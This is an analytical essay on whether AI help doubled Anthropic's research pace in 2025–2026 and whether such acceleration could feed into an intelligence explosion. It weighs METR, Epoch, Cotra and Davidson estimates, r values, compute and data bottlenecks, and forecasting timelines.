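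y = a + b / (t₀ − t)

which becomes infinite at the date t₀. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier models and checked how well it predicted the next six months. It then added one more observation, fitted the curve again, and continued in this way to the end of the data. A curve that merely bends to fit the past tends to do badly on such a test.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, the mathematics index, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. In Epoch's list of record scores (Epoch AI), the top score for a non-reasoning model rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, about 10 points a year.

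Several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact shape of the growth. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, allows only five attempts to write working code, and provides no outside tools. Reinforcement learning has not concentrated on work like this, which may be why progress did not speed up. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for this test, so it could have missed a change.

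In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the record ECI score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. If these changes and Anthropic's later one are steps in the same process, the pace of improvement keeps rising. A straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, as dprkay notes, so a series of ever steeper lines would mean faster than exponential growth. If each company instead sped up only once, at a different date, progress may not be continuing to accelerate.

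### Did reinforcement learning reach Anthropic later?

The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once. The record scores began rising faster in 2024 mostly because OpenAI sped up, and its new reasoning models overtook everyone else's. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, so it then caught up and began to set the records itself. Because the two doublings happened at different companies, they did not combine to make the record scores rise four times as fast as they originally did.

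Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to help from AI, because coding agents were too weak at the time. Nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic's acceleration could have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

An industry's total revenue growth can speed up even if no company's does. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The combined growth rate rose because Anthropic made up a growing share of the total.

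nostalgebraist's explanation accounts for the similar size of the two changes. It also fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since some of those developers had already sped up. But it leaves some things unexplained. Anthropic was already using reinforcement learning well before October 2025, and it probably produced most of the seven-point gain from Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet, since the loss hardly changed. The argument therefore needs a large increase in the scale of this training in late 2025, and the figures that would confirm or refute one are not public.

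Reinforcement learning also can't explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because OpenAI measures that loss before reinforcement learning begins. And its effect should eventually weaken. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of its computing from 1 to 50 per cent gets a fiftyfold increase, but it can't do so again without more chips or a smaller model. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. The unreleased models that METR examined through October showed no slowdown, which is weak evidence that something else had started to contribute.

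### Two years of pretraining work at once

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the loss curve that is specific to OpenAI. It argues that the company tried and failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved its problems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model internally named "Spud" as two years of research bearing fruit at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, almost exactly when the curve turns downwards. OpenAI could then have combined the delayed improvements with chips it had been unable to use fully. gw thinks any other explanation needs to do better than this one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

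The rest of the curve supports this. OpenAI released GPT-4 within about a year of GPT-3.5, and its loss was 0.08 lower. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the loss then changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was the much larger GPT-4.5 in early 2025, whose loss GPT-5.5 only roughly matched in 2026. METR's slow rate of 0.022 a year is therefore an average of one large drop and a long period of almost no progress. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 over roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year. The pace since February is less than three times that average.

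Larger training runs might explain much of the drop. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on internet text was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used for training. If the same law held for OpenAI's code, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take

(0.91 / 0.76)^20 ≈ 37

times as much effective compute. The largest training runs in the industry had been growing about four- or fivefold a year, so two years of delayed growth would provide a factor of 16 to 25. Better algorithms and data would need to provide only about another factor of two. This is a very rough calculation, because a different exponent changes the answer a lot. An exponent of −0.1, for example, gives only a sixfold increase. But neither figure would require a sudden leap in the quality of research.

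Raschka would like to see the same graph with computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI's new models follow the old relationship between loss and computation, the company has mainly trained larger models. If they have a much lower loss for the same computation, its methods have improved, though people rather than AI might have made most of the improvements.

gw's explanation has nothing to say about Anthropic, and it doesn't exclude AI help at OpenAI, since agents could have helped to solve the old problems or to combine the delayed improvements. It does imply that the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone.

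### Larger models and more computing power

METR could look directly at Anthropic's training computation, and it was confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the acceleration there. This is one of its most useful findings, because more computing power is otherwise the simplest explanation for better models.

Models' scores can jump even when computing power grows steadily, if a company uses much less of it on some models than on others. dprkay suggests this may be why Anthropic's Mythos Preview is so much better than Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview may have used about as much computation as the trend from Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would suggest, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may have used substantially less. Mythos Preview belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, which was previously Anthropic's largest. A larger model would explain a sudden rise in scores but not faster improvement afterwards.

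The smaller Opus models have also been improving fast, by about 35 points a year in dprkay's fit. That is faster than the Mythos line, so the two would soon meet if both trends continued. dprkay partly attributes this pace to Anthropic training the Opus models on Mythos's output, which lets them catch up. If so, part of their improvement would be a delayed effect of the same jump.

### Could the measurements be misleading?

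Changing the tokenizer, the system that divides text into fragments for a model, can distort a loss curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o used another, and Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 5 per cent fewer fragments, each fragment contains more code and is harder to predict. An equally good model would then have a loss about 5 per cent higher, such as about 0.905 instead of 0.860. This could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early slope look too flat. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't have produced the steep fall in 2026.

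OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. A small sample adds less error than one might expect, because every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually difficult passage raises all of their losses. The sample would produce a false acceleration only if it favoured the 2026 models in particular.

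A change in the training data could do that. If OpenAI trained its newer models on a larger share of code, they would predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, which is not a fair comparison between models with different training data. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

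If the same is true at the largest scale, much of the progress in pretraining comes from collecting and filtering text. AI can help with that too, so we can't tell from this finding whether people or AI did the work. But it does mean that a fall in loss on one company's code may be a poor measure of general ability.

Benchmark indexes have a different weakness. Researchers design new benchmarks to challenge the latest models, and companies train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. When reasoning models arrived, both groups turned to long mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check. The ECI and METR's time horizon could therefore have sped up together in 2024 because they favour similar tasks, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it seems. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.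 dprkay adds that each score is highly uncertain and that the apparent change of slope might just be noise.

These problems cast more doubt on how large the acceleration is than on whether it happened. The loss curve and the capabilities indexes use different data and have different faults. For example, an error in OpenAI's tokenizer could distort its pretraining loss but not Anthropic's benchmark scores.

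### How much is left for AI to explain?

AI help could explain the changes at both companies, whereas delayed pretraining could explain only OpenAI's and a late start with reinforcement learning only Anthropic's. Anthropic's pace changed around October 2025 and OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply about four months later, which is roughly when coding agents became much more useful. One common cause is simpler than two unrelated ones. But companies also copy each other's methods and compete for the same researchers and chips, so they could speed up together for other reasons.

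The timing counts against AI as the original cause of the acceleration. A model that Anthropic's staff were using in October 2025 came from research done months earlier. In the first half of that year, experienced programmers in METR's trial took longer when they used AI. dprkay expects a further delay while researchers learn to use a new model well. METR itself judges that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had become the main factor by October 2026.

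METR fits the whole year with a single straight line, so this account can only be right if the other factors weakened as AI's contribution grew. They could have weakened if the early gains came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning. It would be a coincidence if the two changes balanced exactly, but the scores are too noisy to show whether they did. dprkay thinks the pace may have been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently doubled it. A gradual rise like that would be better evidence of a growing contribution from AI than one sudden doubling.

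People at Anthropic disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured a factor other than AI, which Anthropic redacted. METR's figure of 80 per cent is a subjective estimate, and outsiders can't see much of the evidence behind it.

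Cotra suggests checking whether AI could have had such a large effect by working out how much AI would have had to help each researcher.

1. Effective compute grows through more training computation and better software. Suppose that both used to contribute equally, each adding 1 unit of growth a year, for a total of 2.
2. Doubling the total to 4 while computation still adds 1 means that software must add 3. Software progress has to triple. If computation used to contribute only half as much as software, it has to speed up 2.5 times.
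3. Research also needs computation for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labour, so two to three times the output from the same chips takes four to nine times the labour.
4. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's guess is about tenfold.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. That is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate and three times the median that Anthropic's research teams gave in March, when they were using Mythos Preview. METR treats the informal polls as very loose evidence, and people have previously misjudged AI's effect just after using it. Cotra's estimate is sensitive to the third step. A smaller uplift would be enough if labour mattered more than computation for experiments,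 but even 12 times might be too little if experiments mattered more.

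## Will the speed-up feed on itself or run into limits?

Anthropic's doubled pace of research would become an explosion only if the resulting better models sped up research again, and kept doing so. By December 2026 at most one such doubling had happened, so most of the argument is about whether a second would follow and how soon.

### From one doubling to the next

Cotra estimates that AI has to speed up Anthropic's researchers roughly tenfold to double the company's overall pace. A speed-up of four to nine times would make algorithms improve two to three times as fast, and the rest is needed because researchers have already used the easy ideas. She pictures each researcher getting ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, because ten researchers rarely get ten times as much done as one.

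Ideas keep getting harder to find, and Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about the old rate, so progress would gradually slow again if the uplift stayed at ten. AI therefore has to keep getting better at research just to maintain twice the old pace.

Cotra thinks it could do much more than that. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes her extrapolation. About a year's worth of progress took AI from a modest speed-up to roughly doubling the pace. At the new pace, the next doubling should take six months, the one after that three months, and the next six weeks:

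6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

Cotra calls this naive. It assumes smooth acceleration. She expects software to reach a ceiling before the pace becomes infinite, though she thinks the ceiling is very far away.

Her assumptions also determine how much labour each doubling needs. Suppose that before AI helped, computing power and software each contributed one unit of progress a year. Suppose also that computing power still contributes one unit a year, and that software progress grows with the square root of labour.

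| Overall pace | Months from now | Software progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0 | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 6 | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 9 | 15 times | 225 times |
| 16 times | 10.5 | 31 times | 961 times |

Research labour would have to grow more than a hundredfold in ten and a half months, even if new ideas did not get harder to find. No company could hire that fast. AI labour might grow that fast, because better software lets the same chips run more AI workers and makes each one more capable, but a single doubling is weak evidence that it would.

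The dates depend heavily on how much progress the first doubling took. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) estimates that capabilities rose over the same period by about two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If each doubling requires that much progress, the next one will take 12 months and the whole series 24. Even if Cotra's figure of one year's worth is right, each later doubling might require twice as much progress as the one before, in which case each would take 12 months. The pace would then be eight times the original after two years, but it would never become infinite.

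### Is the uplift really tenfold?

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI help explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the main cause, but not faster growth in computation for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would have good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of computation for experiments would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

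Tadepalli also calculates that, in this model, making every researcher seven times as fast is worth as much to a company as having about 50 times as many researchers. By that reckoning, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI models, but Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's staff would disagree.

When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, the newest AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent.

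This comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI may benefit less from AI than Anthropic does. But for the uplift to be tenfold, GPT-5.2 would already have had to make researchers almost eight times as fast, so a true figure well below ten seems more likely. If extra chips account for the difference, the feedback loop is weaker than Cotra's extrapolation assumes, because a better model can speed up researchers immediately but can only help to pay for more chips.

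### Estimates of r

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if r is above 1. Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Researchers usually estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them made by Epoch AI.

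| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant to modern AI, and its estimate has a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Even that range assumes that the number of people publishing papers is a good measure of research effort. The last figure in the table is the least reliable. It is a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year divided by growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

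Eth and Davidson then adjust r by judgement. They might double it to allow for improvements after training, such as better tools for the model to use, and double it again for new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made all of this progress while computing power was growing, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth. They put the chance of a software explosion at 30 to 60 per cent if hardware stayed fixed and society didn't intervene.

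Other estimates are also close to the threshold. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses 1.25 but allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in one of the two numbers behind it. Tadepalli's central figures for yearly growth are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research labour, a ratio of about 1.1. The range for efficiency alone is 0.42 to 2.02.

A range of 0.5 to 2 is consistent with both an explosion within two years and a loop that takes centuries to make the same progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accordingly calls the evidence inconclusive but recommends preparing for an explosion.

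More data of the same kind might not settle the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that the estimate depends on how one defines a field. A narrow definition leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, while a broad one includes people whose work didn't. Economists have also tested these growth equations mainly on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold at many times that rate.

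### Ideas that get harder to find

In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity had halved about every 13 years. Sceptics often cite this work as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

But r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Chip density doubled about 20 times over those four decades, while research effort doubled just over four times, which gives an r of about 5. Ideas about chips became much harder to find, but each one improved chips so much that r stayed far above 1. For the American economy as a whole, the same method gives an r of about a third. Bloom's findings therefore count against an explosion only if AI software is more like the whole economy than like chips, and direct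 estimates of r for AI software fall between the two.

No value of r can last forever, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see little reason to think the limit lies just above human ability. People need far less computation to learn than AI models do, so training could in principle become many times more efficient.

### Tasks that only people can do

Estimates of r assume that AI does all of the research. If it does only 90 per cent of the work, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at tenfold, however fast AI does its share.

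The tenfold cap assumes that nothing can make up for a shortage of human work. In practice, a laboratory might compensate for a shortage of good judgement by running more experiments, or choose projects that need less judgement. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero if tasks can't replace one another at all and rises as replacing them gets easier. If people do a share h of the tasks, AI does unlimited amounts of the rest, and σ is below 1, the cap is

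(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

With h at 10 per cent, the cap is 10 if σ is zero, 100 if σ is 0.5 and 1,000 if σ is two thirds. Tadepalli reports that models of AI-driven growth use values of σ between 0.5 and 0.67. Those values are based on how easily machines replace workers across the economy, but deciding which experiment to trust may be harder to automate than assembly-line work. Tadepalli's own range for σ starts at zero.

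The cap rises whenever AI learns another task that humans still do, so it would permanently stop an explosion only if AI could never do some necessary part of research.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for each as a separate bottleneck. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run more AI researchers only by running fewer experiments, unless its software becomes more efficient.

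*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates how well labour can replace computing power, using data from four AI laboratories between 2014 and 2024. In its baseline model, labour is a good substitute, so a shortage of chips might not prevent an explosion. Its second model accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier and puts the elasticity of substitution (σ) at about zero, which means extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

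The two models lead to different conclusions about the same history. Suppose a laboratory has 100 times as much computing power per researcher as it used to, but a useful experiment also takes 100 times as much. Its researchers are far better equipped by the first measure, but by the second, each can run only as many useful experiments as before. The choice between the two models therefore depends on whether researchers can still learn anything about large AI models from small experiments.

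Small experiments can often show how larger models will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, and that plentiful AI labour could find bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and learn more from each result. AI labour could also go into work that needs little computation, such as improving the tools around a finished model. But an experiment may not reveal much if the best model is many generations ahead of the one being tested, and researchers could use the computation they save on ever larger tests.

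Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training computation. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. He finds a milder view more plausible, in which scarce computing power would stop the speed-up at several times the present pace, but one doubling can't test that view. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

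### Training time

A new algorithm can't improve the AI that does the research until a training run is complete, and a large run can take months. This delay could prevent an explosion if every run took equally long. But a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model.

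If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into

2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 months

If each run takes 75 per cent as long as the last, the total is eight months. In practice the runs can't keep shrinking forever because, as Ord argues, training and testing will take some minimum time. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's estimate that retraining would make the move from automated AI research to superhuman AI take up to three times as long. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But they add that shorter runs use up some of the gains from better software, and if r is only slightly above 1, the remaining gains may not be enough to keep progress accelerating.

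### Algorithms that need larger models

Some algorithms give large gains only in very large training runs. The transformer, for instance, has a large advantage over older designs at high levels of computation but a fairly small one at low levels. This could make past estimates of r too high. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains why with invented numbers. Suppose a new design makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. If a company discovers it and then scales up, researchers looking back will record a fourfold gain. During a software explosion the company couldn't scale up, so its gain would be much smaller.

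Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably compare models only a few months or a year apart. In another invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the computation it used in 2025. Matching that model with the 2025 algorithms would take 3.3 times as much computation as the new algorithms used. When the company tests the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, their advantage is 2.5 times, so most of the measured gain does not depend on the increase in scale.

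Still, the correction lowers r by about a quarter, because a 3.3-fold gain is 1.74 doublings and a 2.5-fold gain is 1.32. That would hardly matter if r were 3, but it would lower an estimate of 1.25 to about 0.95. Davidson's example also covers only algorithms that researchers have already found. If they tend to find new ideas by seeing what works at larger scales, fixed hardware would also slow down discovery.

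### Progress that comes from data

The speed-up may also slow if gains from data run out. Patel and Han found that changes in data made small-scale training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while changes in model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made training about 44 times as efficient, with data accounting for roughly two thirds of the doublings in efficiency. If the gains from data ended and nothing replaced them, any r based on that progress would fall to about a third of its value.

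These gains could end, because some of them are hard to repeat. In 2019, a leading public collection contained about nine billion word fragments, taken from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had recommended. By 2025, collections drew on the whole internet and used trained filters to select the most useful pages. That expansion can't be repeated, and filtering the same pages again brings smaller gains each time. Models can write new training text themselves, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works.

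They also give reasons not to apply their result directly to the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from carefully chosen text. Much of the work on model designs made very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small runs can't measure.

Greenblatt replies that AI could also speed up work on data. A researcher can train small models on different selections of text to see which selection works best, and automated researchers could do this on a huge scale. Patel seems to have found this kind of argument convincing. Two months after publishing the result with Han, Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

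### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case against an intelligence explosion in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. He argues that it would be extraordinary for growth to keep accelerating until machines are vastly more intelligent than people, so defenders of the idea need correspondingly strong evidence. He also argues that new ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks can slow progress, that chips face physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady improvement in performance, for example in games.

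The point about performance depends on the measurement scale, as the dispute over chess ratings shows. Physical limits may also be too distant to matter. But Thorstad's demand for evidence is a reasonable response to Cotra's extrapolation from one uncertain doubling to "extreme superintelligence within a year".

His list of obstacles also shows a weakness in the usual replies, which consider each limit separately and show that it probably wouldn't stop an explosion. Several moderate limits could still stop one together. Suppose that r would be 2 with unlimited computing power. If a shortage of experiments reduces it by a third, and the loss of scale-dependent algorithms reduces the remainder by a quarter, r falls to 1, though neither limit would have brought it that low alone.

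### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects these limits to be overcome very soon. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company would rather have such an AI alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

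Their most important input is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration. They infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (about 2 to the power 0.8). Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent.

They used several methods to forecast when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

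| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
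| The group's full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The forecasts agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most of them rely on METR's report, statements by Anthropic's staff or Anthropic's own figures. If AI's share of the acceleration is much smaller than METR thinks, several of the forecasts are too early for the same reason.

The full model's February date needs particular caution. The model simulates many possible futures with different assumptions, and the authors kept only those in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The date therefore comes from combinations of assumptions that they had recently considered very unlikely. It moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. They tried to find out why the original model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

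Research taste matters a great deal in these models. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) divides it into two skills: predicting which small-scale results will hold up in a large model, and judging whether a better score means a better model. The second is hard to train because no automatic test can grade it. In ronbodkin's version of the model, AI beats top experts in June 2027 if it improves at both skills as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes. If it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029.

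Tadepalli objects to the last step, from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything. AI may need data from other fields that laboratories can't produce internally, and METR's report contains no evidence about that. Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in the autumn, apparently without better internal models. This would be surprising if a laboratory's pace already depended mainly on such models.

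Other forecasters disagree less than one might expect. According to Häggström, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil puts the chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 per cent. Erdil, who led the research behind GATE's figure for r, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation.

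The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described an explosion in 2027, which was their most likely year, but their median dates were later. Kokotajlo's median had just moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By the beginning of 2026, he didn't expect even an AI that could replace a company's human programmers until late 2029.

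In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought that date forward to mid-2028. New data showed that METR's time horizon was growing faster, but Kokotajlo also changed a judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he now thought that such an AI would need to complete tasks that take a person one year, rather than three. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly. The three forecasters had started to base their model on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace them.

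The group's record on *AI 2027* is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and by July they had raised this to about 75 per cent. Yet in November they judged the speed-up from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario. These findings can both be true if AI can speed up research with less ability than they expected, which is also Davidson's main conclusion from METR's report. But the same mismatch would also appear if METR had credited AI with gains that had other causes.

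## What evidence would tell these accounts apart?

Every account of an intelligence explosion can explain why AI progress at Anthropic became about twice as fast. Ordinary technological progress can explain it too, since a good new tool can speed up work once, after which the pace levels off. The accounts differ in what they predict will happen next, and in what they predict would happen if someone removed the people or the AI from the research.

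### Where the predictions conflict

The standard picture combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists three: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. A sluggish economy would be evidence against rapid transformation, but it would be little evidence about whether AI is taking over AI research.

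Defenders of these accounts have made few exact predictions, so the table shows what each account implies, given what it treats as the cause of growth.

| Account | Doubling times | Lead of the front laboratory | One model against an organised group at equal cost | Removing people or AI from research | Wider economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard picture | Keep shrinking over many doublings | Grows | Any advantage of the group fades as models improve | Removing people eventually costs nothing; removing AI stops nearly everything | Little change at first, then growth far above anything on record |
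| Partial explosion | Shrink for a few rounds or in a few fields, then lengthen | Grows, then rivals catch up | Depends on the field | Removing either costs a lot | A burst in some industries |
| Social account | Shrink as groups grow or organise better, even with the same models | Goes to whoever organises best | The group wins by a growing margin | Mixed teams do better than people or AI alone | Growth rises wherever people and AI work together |
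| Informational account | Shrink as knowledge becomes easier to find and combine | Shrinks, because methods spread | Little difference if both have the same knowledge | Losing access to shared knowledge does more harm than losing either | Growth rises broadly as knowledge spreads |
| Ordinary progress | Shorten once, then stay constant or lengthen | Stays small | Depends on the task | Removing people stops research; removing AI slows it by a fixed factor | Steady growth, perhaps slightly faster for some years |

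The standard picture makes only a weak prediction about groups, because an AI that took over research would probably run as multiple copies. If organised groups of weaker models kept beating stronger models, that would be strong evidence against the standard picture.

The leading laboratory's lead is better measured in months than in ability. If it stays three months ahead of its nearest rival while both double their pace, the gap in ability doubles even though neither is pulling away. The standard picture implies that the lead should grow in months, because the leader's better AI speeds up its research more than the rival's AI does. Outsiders can't measure this well, since companies use models internally before releasing them. Google DeepMind's catching up in the autumn of 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against a growing lead.

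Doubling times are the most direct evidence, provided that people agree in advance on what to count. For a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) defines a threefold acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. The yearly growth factor would have to be cubed. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier period, for example, it would now have to grow a thousandfold a year, because six years at the first rate and two years at the second both multiply it by a million.

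The definition compares two models by how much more computation the older model's algorithms would have needed to match the newer model, if a team had about three months to adapt those algorithms. No single benchmark covers models so far apart in ability, so the definition relies on an imagined panel of experts to judge when two models are equally good.

METR asked eight people with experience in AI or in forecasting its progress, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records on general questions, how likely a threefold acceleration was. The experts' median estimate was 20 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, they gave 20.5 and 18 per cent. That evidence would bring the superforecasters close to the experts, whose estimate would barely change, and both groups would still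 think a threefold acceleration unlikely.

Even a clear threefold acceleration would not show which account is right. The definition counts growth in computing power as well as better algorithms, so a company could meet it by spending more on computing power. And a single two-year period can't show whether doubling times are still shrinking.

### Progress with staff and chips held fixed

Laboratories keep hiring people and buying chips, which makes it hard to see what AI contributes. An experiment could hold both constant.

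1. A laboratory sets up two research groups with the same number of people and the same chips, and keeps them that way for 18 months.
2. One group gets each new AI model as it appears. The other keeps the model it started with.
3. Both groups read the same outside research, so imported ideas help them equally.
4. Every few months, the laboratory measures how much computation each group's methods need to reach a fixed result.

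The group with the old model shows how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the gap between the groups shows how much difference better AI makes. The measure in the last step is one of 14 that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

This version tests only half of the feedback loop, because the new models come from the rest of the company, whose stock of chips is growing. In a stricter version, the group could use only AI that it had trained itself on its fixed chips. If its methods improved faster and faster, the group's own results would be driving the speed-up. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter considered a case much like this, a simulated society running on fixed computing power. He thought an intelligence explosion there implausible, even if its members improved their algorithms. Eth and Davidson think one is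 about as likely as not, so the stricter experiment would test a point on which they and Hutter disagree.

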